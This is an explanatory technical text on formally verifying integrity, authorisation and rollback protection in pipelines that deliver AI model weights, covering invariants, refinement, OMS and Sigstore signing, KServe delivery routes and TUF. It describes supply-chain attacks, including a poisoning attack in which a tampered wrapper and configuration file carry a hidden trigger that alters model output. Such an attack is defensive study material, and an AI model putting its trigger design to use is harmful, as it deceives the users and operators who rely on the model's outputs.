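# Formal verification of integrity and rollback protection in the delivery of AI model weights

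## Model weights, delivery pipelines, invariants and refinement

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually checked by software, to show that a design has a stated property. For AI model weights, the design is a delivery pipeline, the route files take from the developer who trained a model to the servers that answer users' requests. The pipeline should ensure that servers run only releases approved by someone with authority, that the files arrive unaltered, and that an attacker cannot bring back an old release. Stating these properties precisely enough to prove them takes some vocabulary from cryptography and the theory of programs.

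### What travels, and through whose hands

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. RAND, the American research organisation, uses the term for all the learnable parameters a model gets from training on massive datasets. The weights and the code that runs them determine the model's outputs, so anyone who replaces the weights changes the model.

Model weights are large files. The common fp16 format uses two bytes per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, timed deliveries at 2, 14 and 140 GB, the sizes of models with 1, 7 and 70 billion weights. On his test machine, a server fetching the largest model from object storage took about 40 minutes to reach its first prediction. A proof should therefore not treat installing a release as one instantaneous step, because a crash or another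 failure can occur partway through.

The developer produces a release, which is one numbered set of model files. An approver decides whether the release may go into service, and a signer uses a secret key to mark it as genuine. A hub stores it for download. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine-learning files, lists Hugging Face, Kaggle and ModelScope among the public hubs, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports more than two million models on Hugging Face alone. A converter may compute a new file from the weights, such as a quantized copy that uses fewer bits for each number. A client downloads the release, checks it and passes it to the model server, which loads and runs the weights.

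In KServe, an open-source platform for serving models on clusters of machines, the client is a small program that runs to completion before the model server starts. Kliukovkin points out that it is the platform's only component that observes every downloaded byte. In a small company, one person may be developer, approver and signer. The roles are still worth defining separately, because a stolen signing key and a careless approval invalidate different claims.

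### Digests and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a digest. A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes long, whether the file holds a paragraph or 140 GB. Changing even one bit of the file changes the digest, for all practical purposes. Different files with the same digest must exist, since there are more possible files than digests, but nobody knows a feasible way to find two of them for a sound hash function. Proofs about delivery therefore assume that files with equal digests are equal, and they should state that assumption.

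A matching digest shows that the client has the bytes it expected, but not who chose them. An attacker who controls the hub can replace both a file and the digest published beside it, so the expected digest has to come from a source the attacker cannot modify.

Digital signatures let a recipient check a message's origin. The signer computes the signature from the message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. *Digital Signatures*, from the American standards body NIST, says a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it after signing. Both assurances depend on the key staying secret. *Sentry* describes how Sigstore, a widely used signing framework, hashes the content and then signs the short digest. For a release of many files, it is natural to sign a manifest, which lists the files with their digests.

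Files missing from the manifest get no protection. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes signing the weights but not the accompanying templates and metadata as common practice, and its attack exploits this omission. Converting a model changes its bytes and therefore its digests, so the old signature no longer verifies. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) makes the same point about fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, which changes some of the parameters and so requires the model to be measured and signed again.

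A valid signature over a complete manifest does not prevent a rollback attack. As Kliukovkin notes, anything the trusted identity ever signed still verifies, so an attacker who controls storage can serve last year's release with its original signature, without forging anything. A signature check cannot detect this because it covers one release in isolation, and whether that release is older than what the server already had depends on the server's history. Reasoning about rollback therefore requires a description of the system that includes its history.

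### States, events and invariants

A delivery pipeline is usually described as a state machine. A state assigns values to a few variables. An event is a possible change of state, with a guard (the condition under which it may happen) and an action (what it changes). A toy client, for example, has three variables: the set of approved release numbers, the release it last fetched to disk, and the release it has installed.

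```
initially   approved = {1},  fetched = 1,  installed = 1

Approve(r)  when r ∉ approved          then approved := approved ∪ {r}
Fetch(r)    when r ∈ approved          then fetched := r
Install     when fetched ≠ installed   then installed := fetched
```

This toy example omits the weights themselves. The guard of Fetch represents all digest and signature checks, and the example treats approvals as permanent.

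An invariant is a statement that holds in every reachable state, that is, every state the system can get to from its starting point. "The installed release is approved" is an invariant of the toy. To prove such a thing one normally uses induction: show that the statement holds at the start, then show that every event preserves it. Hoang, in *An Introduction to the Event-B Modelling Method*, writes the second part as a proof obligation, a formula that someone (or some software) must prove:

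> I(v), G(x, v), Q(x, v, v′) ⊢ I(v′)

The proof must show that if the invariant I holds for the variables v, the guard G holds for the event's parameters x, and the action Q takes v to new values v′, then I also holds for v′.

This approach fails on the toy model. In a state with approved = {1}, installed = 1 and fetched = 7, the installed release is approved, so the hypothesis holds, yet Install puts release 7 into service. The toy model can never reach that state, because Fetch accepts only approved releases, but the proof obligation involves only the invariant and the event, and the invariant does not constrain the fetched release. The fix is to prove the stronger invariant that the fetched and installed releases are both approved. Every event preserves this invariant, because Approve only enlarges the approved set, Fetch's guard rejects unapproved releases, and Install copies a release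 already known to be approved.

An invariant that each event preserves in this way, given only the invariant itself and the event's guard, is an inductive invariant. The strengthened statement about the client is one and the original is not, though both are true. Merz, in *The Specification Language TLA+*, calls finding the inductive invariant the creative step of the proof, and remarks that it usually contains design information. It does here. The extra clause records that the client checks a release when it fetches it and relies on the disk afterwards. Add a fourth event in which an intruder changes `fetched` to whatever he likes, and no amount of strengthening will save the proof, because the original claim is now false. (Engineers know this problem as the gap between check and use.)

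The toy example is also vulnerable to rollback. After installing release 2, the client may fetch release 1 again and install it, because release 1 is still approved. The proof that only approved releases run is still correct, but the invariant does not rule out returning to an older approved release.

### Safety and liveness

The property "the installed release number never goes down" would rule out rollback to an earlier release. It compares successive states, so a modeller who wants to express it as an invariant has to add a variable that records the highest number installed so far. In either form, it is a safety property.

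In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the definitions that most of the field still uses. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. Informally, a safety property rules out some bad thing. Formally, P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can extend to an execution in P. For the client, the bad thing is installing an unapproved release. The violation happens at a definite step, and nothing the client does later undoes it.

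A liveness property requires some good thing to happen eventually. Formally, a property P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has some continuation β such that αβ is in P. One example is "After the approver passes a newer release, the client eventually installs it." No finite log can refute this property, since the client could still install the release after the log ends.

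Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the client runs only approved releases until it installs release 5, which it eventually does" combines a safety property (the client runs nothing unapproved before installing release 5) with a liveness property (it eventually installs release 5). The split is useful because safety is proved with invariants, and liveness by showing that some quantity, such as the number of files still to download, keeps decreasing and cannot decrease forever.

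Proving safety alone is not enough. The newsletter Computer Things gives the standard warning that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. A client that never installs anything is immune to rollback, but it is useless and may be stuck on weights with a known flaw. Liveness is harder to prove in this setting, because an attacker who cuts the network cable can stop any update under any protocol. A liveness proof has to assume some form of fairness, roughly that events which stay possible eventually occur, and that is a lot to assume for a download across a hostile network. Merz defines the weak version of fairness as the requirement that an action must eventually happen if it remains enabled from some point onwards.

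### Refinement

The toy model fetches a release in one step, but real clients take several. One can leave the toy model unchanged, write a second, more detailed model, and prove that it refines the toy model, which means that the toy model allows every behaviour of the detailed one. For example, a client that downloads a release in 500 pieces, checks each digest and only then marks the release as fetched refines a client that fetches in a single step.

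Most steps of the detailed client, such as writing piece 312 to disk, leave the three variables of the abstract toy model unchanged. The abstract model therefore has to allow steps in which nothing changes, which Merz calls stuttering steps. Without them, the two models would be hard to compare. The step that completes the last check corresponds to Fetch.

Hoang gives three obligations for each detailed event that corresponds to an abstract one. The detailed guard must imply the abstract guard, so the detailed client acts only when the abstract client could have. The detailed action must have an effect that the abstract action permits. The event must also preserve the gluing invariant, which relates the detailed variables to the abstract ones, for example "`fetched` is r only if every file of release r is on disk with the right digest". In Hoang's worked example, a course-booking system,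 about half of the proof obligations fall in the last refinement, where new variables replace the old ones.

Any invariant proved of the simple model then holds of the detailed one, through the gluing invariant. Liveness needs more care, because a detailed client whose guards are never true trivially meets the first obligation. A refinement may therefore turn a working client into one that refuses everything, unnoticed. Hoang treats freedom from this kind of deadlock as a separate obligation.

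### Two notations, and two ways of checking

Event-B and TLA+ are established notations for such models. The *Rodin Handbook* describes Event-B as a formal method for system-level modelling and analysis. An Event-B model is organised into contexts, which contain fixed facts such as the set of all releases, and machines, which contain variables, invariants and events. Its toolset, Rodin, supports proofs about each model and about refinement between models.

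TLA+, designed by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, has no special construct for events. A specification is one logical formula, typically of the shape Init ∧ □[Next]ᵥ ∧ L: the system starts in a state satisfying Init, every step satisfies Next or leaves the variables v unchanged, and the fairness conditions L hold. A prime marks a variable's value after the step, so the toy's last event becomes

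```
Install ≜ fetched ≠ installed ∧ installed′ = fetched
          ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨approved, fetched⟩
```

Properties are also formulas, so "the client has property F" is the implication Spec ⇒ F, and "the detailed model refines the abstract one" is the implication Conc ⇒ Abs. Because the fairness conditions are part of the formula, a TLA+ refinement also preserves liveness, but it requires proving those conditions for the detailed model.

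One can check a model's properties by proof or by model checking, which is an automatic search. A proof covers every state of the model, for any number of servers and releases that the model permits. A model checker such as TLC, which is used for TLA+, starts from the initial states, follows every possible event and tests the invariants in each state it reaches. It needs no inductive invariant and, when a property fails, it can produce the steps that led to the failure. A failed proof is less informative because the claim may still be true, as it was in the first attempt on the toy model.

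TLC can check only finite instances, and the number of states grows quickly with the size of the instance. Merz checked a small model of clients sharing resources. With three clients and two resources, TLC found 400 distinct states and finished in seconds. Adding a third resource raised the count to 8,000 and the running time to minutes. Treating interchangeable clients and resources as the same cut the 8,000 states to 309, although TLC cannot combine this shortcut with liveness checks. A run that finds no errors with three servers and four releases is therefore decent evidence about a fleet of thousands, but not a proof. TLC also recognises states it has already visited by a short hash, so a collision could cause it to miss part of the state space. For Merz's first run, TLC estimated the chance of a collision at around 1 in 10¹⁴.

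In practice people use both model checking and proof. It seems sensible to run the model checker first, since a minute's search might refute a property that someone would otherwise spend a week trying to prove. Merz also suggests checking the claim that an expected event can never happen. If the check passes, the event's guard is probably wrong, and every safety property that seemed to hold may have held only because the model never changed state.

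### What there is to prove

All of this reasoning is about a formal model of the pipeline, and it applies to the real pipeline only if certain assumptions hold. Some are cryptographic, such as the secrecy of the signing key. Others are about the machines. For example, Kliukovkin's design for checking weights in KServe assumes that the storage and the network may be compromised, but that the server, its operating software and every program that shares the client's disk space can be trusted. Someone also has to show that the running code does what the formal model describes.

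Other claims cannot be stated in the formal model at all. The toy client's state includes release numbers and could easily include digests, but it has no prompts or answers, so no theorem about the client can cover what the weights do once they run. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) has the same limit with an AI system that drives a car. It allows the system any behaviour within fixed bounds and proves properties of the switch that takes control away from the system.

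The question is which claims about delivery we can prove, what we must assume to prove them, and which claims about the delivered model no proof about delivery can establish.

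## Finding where the pipeline checks the weights

In the toy client, one guard represented every digest and signature check. A modeller who does not know where a real pipeline runs these checks may prove a theorem about a check that no program performs. Before writing any formal model, the modeller therefore traces the files from the training cluster to the model server. For each step, the modeller records which component moves the files, what name it uses to request them, and whether any component can compare the files that arrive with the approved files.

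A path in a storage bucket or a revision on a hub is a mutable reference, so whoever controls the storage can later put different files behind the same name. Kliukovkin lists a compromised bucket, a re-pointed hub revision and an intercepted download as ways a server can end up running unverified weights. With digest pinning, the operator writes the expected digest into the server's configuration, and the client refuses any files that don't match it. The configuration then determines which weights can run, so it must also be trusted.

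Names can also change owners. *Sentry* cites a finding by Carlini and colleagues that when a dataset is distributed as links, someone who acquires an expired domain can change the data behind the links to it. A model requested by name has the same weakness wherever a hub lets a new owner take over an abandoned name. *Sentry* also mentions an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, and attributes such attacks to the lack of authenticity checks. That explanation fits the expired domain better than the intern, because a signature only exposes changes made after signing. If an insider alters the weights earlier, the altered files will get a genuine signature.

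### From files to a signed bundle

Much of the current work on signed models relies on one format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a standard for models of any size and file format. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends OMS and explains most of the design choices in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025).

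The signing program first computes a digest of each file in the release, including the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model takes as input. Separate digests let the program hash many files in parallel. They also let a user who needs only some of the files check just those, for example when a hub offers the same weights in several formats. For extremely large files, CoSAI suggests hashing each file in portions.

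The program then collects the file names and digests into a manifest and puts it into canonical form, so that the same files always yield the same bytes to sign. It can also compute a root digest over the whole collection, which gives the model one short identifier for use in other documents. OMS encodes the manifest as an in-toto statement, a general format for claims about software.

After signing the statement, the program wraps the statement and signature in a container called a DSSE envelope. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that this avoids keeping the manifest and its signature in separate files. A Sigstore bundle then wraps the envelope and adds the material that a verifier needs, such as a certificate. The bundle is detached, meaning that it is stored beside the model and leaves the weight files unchanged. CoSAI prefers this to embedding signatures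 in the model files, because embedding would need separate work for every model format.

A verifier goes through the same layers in the opposite direction. It checks the signature on the statement, extracts the expected digests, hashes the files on disk and compares. Write M for the manifest, as a function from file names to digests, F for the files on disk and H for the hash function. The comparison succeeds when

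> ∀ p ∈ dom(M): p ∈ dom(F) ∧ H(F(p)) = M(p)

where dom(M) is the set of file names in the manifest. The formula places no condition on any other file, and this omission has consequences.

A successful check of a basic OMS signature supports only an integrity claim, which is that the model has a given digest. CoSAI separates integrity claims from provenance claims (a given process produced the model from given inputs) and from claims about properties, such as a test score. Each claim ends with "as attested by identity A", and the verifier has to decide whether to believe A.

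Container images, the packaged programs that cloud servers run, have the same limitation. According to Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026), a signature on a Kubernetes image shows that the image went through the official promotion process, but not how it was built or from which source. Projects can fill this gap by publishing signed provenance, but checking it requires knowing the right builder, signing identity and repository for every project, and few people do it. In a proof about model weights, it is therefore safest to take "approved" to mean "signed by an identity on the list", unless the pipeline checks something more.

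### Keys, certificates and Sigstore identities

OMS leaves open how signers prove their identity. The simplest option is a bare key pair, with the client holding each signer's public key. Another option is a certificate, in which an authority (many companies already run one) vouches that the key belongs to a particular organisation. The client can then hold the authority's root certificate instead of a separate key for each signer.

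Sigstore removes the need for a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training job signs a model this way. The job presents an identity token using OpenID Connect, a common protocol for logging in through an outside provider. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate bound to that identity and valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a record of signing events that others can inspect, and the job uploads the model with the certificate and a proof of its log entry. Users can therefore verify the signature long after the certificate expires.

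According to Sigstore, the log exists so that a rogue insider cannot release a model as if the company had signed it. This seems slightly too strong, because an insider who can authenticate as the training job will get a real certificate and produce a valid signature. The log makes the signing visible, which helps if somebody is watching for signatures that the company did not intend.

The options require different assumptions in a formal model. A bare key needs one assumption, that only the signer knows it. A Sigstore identity needs assumptions about the identity provider, the certificate authority, the log, and the security of the account or workflow that signs. Kliukovkin notes that clusters cut off from the internet would have to use keys or certificates, because Sigstore's identity-based checks require access to its public infrastructure.

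With any of these options, the client needs a trusted starting point from outside the bundle. In NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the user downloads the model, the signature and the public certificate from NVIDIA's own catalogue service. Someone who controlled that whole service could presumably give a new user a forged model with a forged signature and certificate to match. A user who had kept the certificate from an earlier, genuine download would notice the forgery.

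### Who signs and who checks in 2026

Some publishers now sign their models routinely. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in the NGC Catalog, its model hub, since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models but labels the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. However, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the large open hubs Kaggle and Hugging Face gave no indication that an uploaded model matched what its makers had intended during training.

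NVIDIA signs models just before publication. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its release, and suggests signing again at publication. A signature made only at publication does not protect the model during that interval, so a proof that starts from the signature must assume that no one tampered with the model before it was signed.

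Checking signatures is less common than signing. A user of NVIDIA's catalogue sees a "Signed" badge beside a model, but has to install a tool and run the verification command to check the copy on disk. NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for serving models, verifies checksums of the files it downloads, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate, external procedure.

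An add-on for Kubernetes, the widely used system for running software on clusters of machines, attempts to automate the check. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces the add-on and notes that existing signing tools leave enforcement to the user. When someone creates a pod (the unit in which Kubernetes runs a program) with a particular label, the add-on inserts a small verification program that runs first. If verification fails, the pod does not start. A pod without the label starts unchecked, and adding the label later has no effect until someone recreates the pod. The software was still in alpha at the time of the post. Kliukovkin also objects that the add-on checks files already on a mounted disk and is not involved in the serving platform's own downloads.

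Model signing protects against a malicious or compromised distributor only when consumers verify the signature, which is mostly a manual step. Even for consumers who do, CoSAI's claim that this risk is "completely eliminated" goes too far, as the KServe study shows.

### Four routes into KServe

When someone asks Kubernetes to start a pod, the request first goes through admission, where policy software can reject it. This works well for container images. The request names an image by its digest, the policy software verifies a signature on that digest, and the container runtime (the program on each machine that downloads and starts images) fetches exactly that image. In a July 2026 study, Kliukovkin examined whether the same check can cover model weights in KServe and found that it depends on how the weights are delivered.

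| Route for the weights | What fetches them | Copy kept on the machine | Can an admission check cover them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Modelcar": a container image that runs beside the model server | Container runtime | Yes | Yes |
| Image volume: a container image mounted as a read-only folder | Kubernetes' agent on the machine | Yes | Yes |
| Container image fetched by KServe's client | Client | No | No |
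| Loose files in a bucket or on a hub | Client | No | No |

The third row is easy to get wrong because the weights are in a container image with a digest, as in the rows above. But the image's name appears in the pod request only as an argument for the client, where image-checking tools do not look, and the client downloads the image after admission has finished. Loose files in a bucket or on a hub have the same problem. An admission policy could look up the current digest behind a bucket path, but the path may lead to different files by the time of the download. A component on the download route therefore has to check the bytes.

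The "yes" entries hold only if the request names the image by digest and the admission tool can find the names of image volumes, which current tools need custom configuration to do. Image volumes are fairly new, and Kubernetes enables them by default only from version 1.35. According to Kliukovkin, loose files are still the usual way to deploy a model.

For loose files, Kliukovkin proposes that KServe's client check the weights after the download and before handing them to the model server. An operator could pin a digest, require a signature from a named identity, or both. In enforcing mode, the pod does not start if the check fails for any reason, including a missing signature or a crashed verifier. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the storage could bypass the check by deleting the signature file. Such an attacker can still stop servers from starting, which he openly accepts. He also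 proposes a warning mode for migration but does not count it as a security control.

A signature requirement alone does not stop an attacker who controls the storage from supplying any older release signed by the named identity, or a different model from the same publisher. For example, IBM's published command for checking a Granite model specifies the expected signer and identity provider but no model or version, so a complete older Granite release signed by the same identity should also pass.

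Kliukovkin's design therefore also compares the model's name and, where the signed statement includes one, its version. Matching the name prevents one model from being substituted for another. Matching an exact version also prevents rollback, provided that nobody can roll back the configuration that states the version. He leaves open how a client should know, in general, that a release is recent enough. Digest pinning is harder to use with hub revisions that are meant to move, because every legitimate update requires a new pin.

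When the study appeared, the proposal was under community review and KServe had not adopted it. *Announcing KServe v0.18* (Spolti, 2026) lists several security changes in the April release, including pinning KServe's own automated build steps to exact hashes, but no signature check for models. Anyone proving something about a KServe deployment should look for such a check in the code of the version they run.

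### What it costs to hash 140 GB

Operators might resist these checks if they made servers much slower to start. Kliukovkin measured how much time computing SHA-256 digests adds to a download. Downloading 140 GB took 2,220 seconds both without any check and with the data hashed as it arrived, a difference of under 0.1%. Hashing in a second pass after the download raised the total to 3,407 seconds, or 53.4% more. At 14 GB the second pass added only 7%, because much of the file was still in memory. The test machine had 32 GB of memory, so at 140 GB it had to read everything from disk again.

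The figures come from one rented virtual machine running a single-node cluster, with the file storage on the same machine and a disk limited to 125 MiB per second. The files were mostly random data, which is reasonable since real weights hardly compress either. This setup is better for comparing methods than for predicting absolute times. The download ran at about 63 MB per second, slow enough that one processor core could easily keep up with the hashing. With much faster storage, hashing might add to the total time. *Sentry* reports a less favorable figure of up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, on an ordinary processor, compared with 34 seconds to save it to disk. Kliukovkin also did not measure signature verification, which should take the same time regardless of file size but may include network requests.

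He measured three of the four routes for speed, leaving out the image fetched by the client. Starting another server on a machine that already held the 140 GB image volume took 11.7 seconds, against 40.7 minutes to download loose files again. The first fetch of an image took about twice as long as a plain download. So an operator who often adds servers has a reason to prefer image volumes that has nothing to do with security, and gets a route that admission checks can cover. (Kliukovkin wrote the code for image volumes and for the client's image fetching, and has published his test software and raw data.)

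### Files outside the manifest

The formula for a successful check covers the files in the manifest. Whether this is enough depends on which files the model server reads. If R is the set of those files, the pipeline also needs

> R ⊆ dom(M)

and nothing in the signature establishes it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* shows what can happen when the condition fails. Its attack leaves the weights alone and changes two other items: the wrapper, which builds the prompt and processes the model's answer, and a configuration file that the wrapper reads. The wrapper contains a hidden marker and the configuration file contains matching digests. Only when both match does the wrapper alter the answer, so an inspector who looks at either file separately is less likely to notice. In the experiments the alteration was harmless, typically an inserted banner.

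The main experiments compared several defences on five models. Without any defence, the altered output came through at rates of 0.91 to 1.00, depending on the model. With signatures that covered the weights but not the wrapper or configuration file, the rates were 0.75 to 0.82. It is hard to see why signatures that don't cover the attacked files should lower the rate at all, so the drop is poor evidence that partial signing gives partial protection. The attack's trigger worked every time its conditions held, and the paper attributes rates below 1.00 to how outputs were displayed, parsed and filtered.

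Ordinary quality tests would probably miss the change. With the altered wrapper, accuracy on SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive text from negative, fell from 91.3% to 90.8%. Scores on other tests with short, definite answers changed by similarly small amounts.

Signing the complete bundle blocks the attack because the changed wrapper no longer matches its digest, provided the attacker is not the signer. A developer who signs a malicious wrapper along with the weights produces a bundle that passes every check. The same reasoning applies to tokenizers, which can be modified to turn the same text into different model input. OMS can protect a tokenizer only if the publisher includes it in the manifest.

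One way to satisfy R ⊆ dom(M) is to require that the folder contain exactly the files in the manifest, dom(F) = dom(M), and that the server read nothing from elsewhere. CoSAI similarly suggests that hubs could reject uploads with extra files. Any exception needs a justification. IBM's command, for example, ignores the `.git` folder and a related settings file, which is harmless as long as the model server never reads them. Wrappers often reach the server separately, inside a container image or from another repository, and then need their own signature and check. A file in the manifest can have a valid digest and still be dangerous, since certain model formats can run code when a program opens them. CoSAI gives a ban on one such format, pickle, as an example of a rule that a client might enforce separately.

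For a deployment that downloads loose files into KServe, with image volumes as the alternative, the completed map looks roughly like this.

| Stage | Check | Who performs it | What one has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training to signing | None, unless the training job signs its own output | Training job, if at all | Everyone who can change the files before signing |
| Signing | Possession of a key, or a login through Sigstore | Signing program; Sigstore's certificate authority | Secrecy of the key, or the identity provider, certificate authority and signing account |
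| Storage on a hub | Signature and completeness of the manifest | Hub, if it chooses to | The hub, unless the client verifies later |
| Conversion to another format | Signature on the original; new signature on the result | Converter | The converter and its signing key |
| Admission, for image volumes | Digest and signature of the image | Admission software, with suitable configuration | Kubernetes' control software and the container runtime |
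| Download of loose files | None by default; a pinned digest or signature under Kliukovkin's proposal | KServe's client | The storage and network by default; under the proposal, the client's code and configuration |
| Disk to model server | Usually none; *Sentry* checks as the weights enter GPU memory | Model server, if at all | The machine and every program that can write to the files after the client's check |

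## Stating authorisation, integrity and rollback protection precisely

The pipeline map shows where a check could run, but someone still has to decide what the check should establish, and English wording tends to hide the hard cases. For example, *From What to How* (Sayar, Messe et al., 2025) defines distribution integrity as the requirement that nobody modify a product during its distribution. A rollback attack leaves every file unmodified, so a pipeline can meet this definition and still deploy the wrong weights.

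### Authorisation

Suppose that the signers sign a pair (n, M), where n is the release number and M is the manifest. S is the set of keys entitled to approve releases, t is the number of keys that must agree, and signed(k, n, M) is true once someone has used key k to sign the pair. Authorisation requires that the installed pair satisfy

> |{k ∈ S : signed(k, n, M)}| ≥ t

The braces denote the set of keys that signed, and the vertical bars denote its size. A set contains each key only once, so nobody can reach a threshold of three by signing three times with the same key. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for securing software updates, has the same rule for its clients. If a pipeline needs approval from two separate groups, the modeller writes one such inequality for each group.

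The signed pair has to include the release number. If the signers signed only M, an attacker could relabel release 7's manifest as release 10, and the old signatures would still verify.

The formula refers only to keys, so it can be true of a file that no authorised person approved. In 2008 an intruder broke into a Red Hat system used for signing packages and got it to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for remote logins. Red Hat believed that the key never left its hardware. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) recounts the case and treats the ability to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to having the key. With t = 1, the formula is true of those malicious packages.

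The toy client treated approvals as permanent. If approvers can withdraw them, the claim "the installed release is approved" becomes false as soon as an approver withdraws approval from a release in service, before any server can react. The modeller can weaken the claim to "the release had enough approvals when the client installed it", which a client can enforce alone. Or the modeller can require servers to stop using the release within some time of the withdrawal, which depends on a message reaching them.

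### Integrity and mixed files

Let B be the files that the model server has loaded, as a function from file names to bytes. Integrity requires that

> ∀ p ∈ dom(B): p ∈ dom(M) ∧ H(B(p)) = M(p)

where M is the manifest of the installed release and H is the hash function. The comparison that a signature verifier makes ranges over the files in the manifest and looks at the disk. This formula ranges over whatever the server loaded, so an unlisted wrapper or tokenizer violates it. It also describes memory, and a client that checks the disk needs a further argument that nothing changed in between.

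It is tempting to write something weaker, that every loaded file matches some approved manifest:

> ∀ p ∈ dom(B): ∃ (n, M) approved: p ∈ dom(M) ∧ H(B(p)) = M(p)

This formula allows a different manifest for each file. A server could load release 9's weights with release 8's tokenizer, and the formula would still be true even though nobody approved that combination. This is a mixed-file attack, which TUF calls mix-and-match. Choosing one manifest and then checking every file against it rules out the attack.

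### Why "never decreases" needs a memory

A modeller can express rollback protection by comparing the installed number with a floor, or by comparing it with its own value one step earlier. With a prime for the value after a step, as in TLA+, the two versions are

> n ≥ floor
>
> n′ ≥ n

The floor version is an ordinary invariant because a single state is enough to evaluate it, whereas the version with the prime concerns a pair of states. If one client stays on release 7 and another goes from 7 to 8 and back to 7, both end in a state with n = 7. An invariant that mentions only n must either allow that state and miss the rollback, or forbid it and wrongly reject the client that stayed on release 7.

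One solution is to check each event. The modeller proves n′ ≥ n separately for every event in the model, and in TLA+ this establishes □[n′ ≥ n]ₙ, meaning that every step either satisfies n′ ≥ n or leaves n alone. Another is to add a history variable, `high`, which starts equal to n. Every installation sets it to the larger of its old value and the new release number. The property then becomes an ordinary invariant:

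> n = high

Installing release r sets n to r and `high` to max(high, r), so the event preserves the invariant exactly when r ≥ high. The proof therefore fails for an Install event with no guard, and the failure reveals the missing guard, r ≥ high.

A history variable exists only for the proof, and adding one cannot change the system's behaviour as long as no guard reads it. The real client needs a guard, so it must store an actual number, which an attacker may try to reset. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes a design that keeps the version in rollback-resistant memory. Without such memory, the design needs a separate counter service; otherwise the protection lasts only while the version stays in working memory.

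New servers are probably the bigger problem for model delivery. A new Kubernetes pod has no previously installed version, so n′ ≥ n does not restrict its first download. Its minimum version has to come from trusted configuration or from a record that the whole fleet shares. Kliukovkin leaves open where KServe would get this minimum.

Release numbers also require a single line of releases. The package manager Guix instead checks the version history and accepts a new version only if it descends from the one in use (*Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix*, 2022). It therefore rejects older versions and unrelated branches. A developer with two fine-tuned variants of a model would need either this kind of check or a separate counter for each variant.

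TUF's definition of a rollback attack is stricter than the condition n′ ≥ n. It covers any offer of software older than what the client knew to be available, whether or not the client had installed that newer version. If a client on release 7 has heard of release 9, an attacker who offers release 8 satisfies n′ ≥ n but commits a rollback attack under TUF's definition, because the minimum acceptable release is the highest the client has seen.

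### Freeze attacks and expiry

A freeze attack violates none of these formulas. After release 9 comes out, the attacker keeps answering the client's requests with release 8's files and signatures. The client stays on a genuine, approved release, and its release number never goes down. No protocol can guarantee that the client will eventually install release 9 if the attacker controls the network.

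TUF therefore asks only that the client notice. Signed metadata carries an expiry date, and the publisher has to keep signing new metadata even when there is no new release. If `now` is the client's clock and e is the expiry time of the latest metadata it accepted, the requirement is roughly

> client reports "up to date" ⇒ now < e

This is a safety property, and it limits how long a freeze can go unnoticed. It relies on the client's clock, and Samuel and colleagues point out that an attacker who can set that clock back, for example through an insecure time server, can hide the expiry.

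A client that detects an attack still does not have its update. *Rollbaccine* (2025) separates rollback detection from rollback resistance for stored data in secure cloud applications. With detection alone, an application never runs on stale data but may be unable to continue, so a rollback attack becomes a denial-of-service attack. Resistance adds recovery, so it is a liveness property as well as a safety property.

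Samuel and colleagues recommend a short expiry time for the metadata file that clients consult first, though at least one to two days if mirrors synchronise once a day. They allow several years for the file that lists the keys. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* treats expiry as a trade-off. If a publisher fails to sign on time, every client gets warnings or errors, and there is often no good answer to what software should do when its metadata expires. The post suggests renewing metadata two or three times as often as necessary.

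If a running model server can't get fresh metadata, it seems reasonable for it to keep serving the installed weights and raise an alarm. The choice is harder for new servers. If they refuse to start without fresh metadata, a signing failure causes an outage as soon as the fleet has to grow.

### The Update Framework's roles and checks

TUF divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys and its own metadata file.

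- The root role lists the keys that every role may use and how many of them must sign.
- The targets role lists the files available for installation, with their lengths and digests. Its file does the job of the manifest.
- The snapshot role lists the current version of every targets file. There can be many, because the targets role may delegate part of its work.
- The timestamp role names the current snapshot file, and an automated process signs this statement frequently.

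The timestamp key has to be online, where it is easier to steal, but a thief cannot get anything installed with that key alone. The root and targets keys are more dangerous if stolen, and they can stay offline.

A client looking for an update first records the time and uses it for every expiry check, so that nothing expires halfway through a 40-minute download. It then processes the root, timestamp, snapshot and targets metadata, in that order, before fetching any files.

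| File | What the client checks | Attack that the check stops |
|---|---|---|
| All metadata | Enough distinct keys of the right role signed it | Arbitrary files |
| Root | Its version is exactly one above the stored version, and enough of both the old and the new keys signed it | Rollback to old keys; unauthorised new keys |
| Timestamp | Neither its own version nor the snapshot version it lists is lower than before | Rollback |
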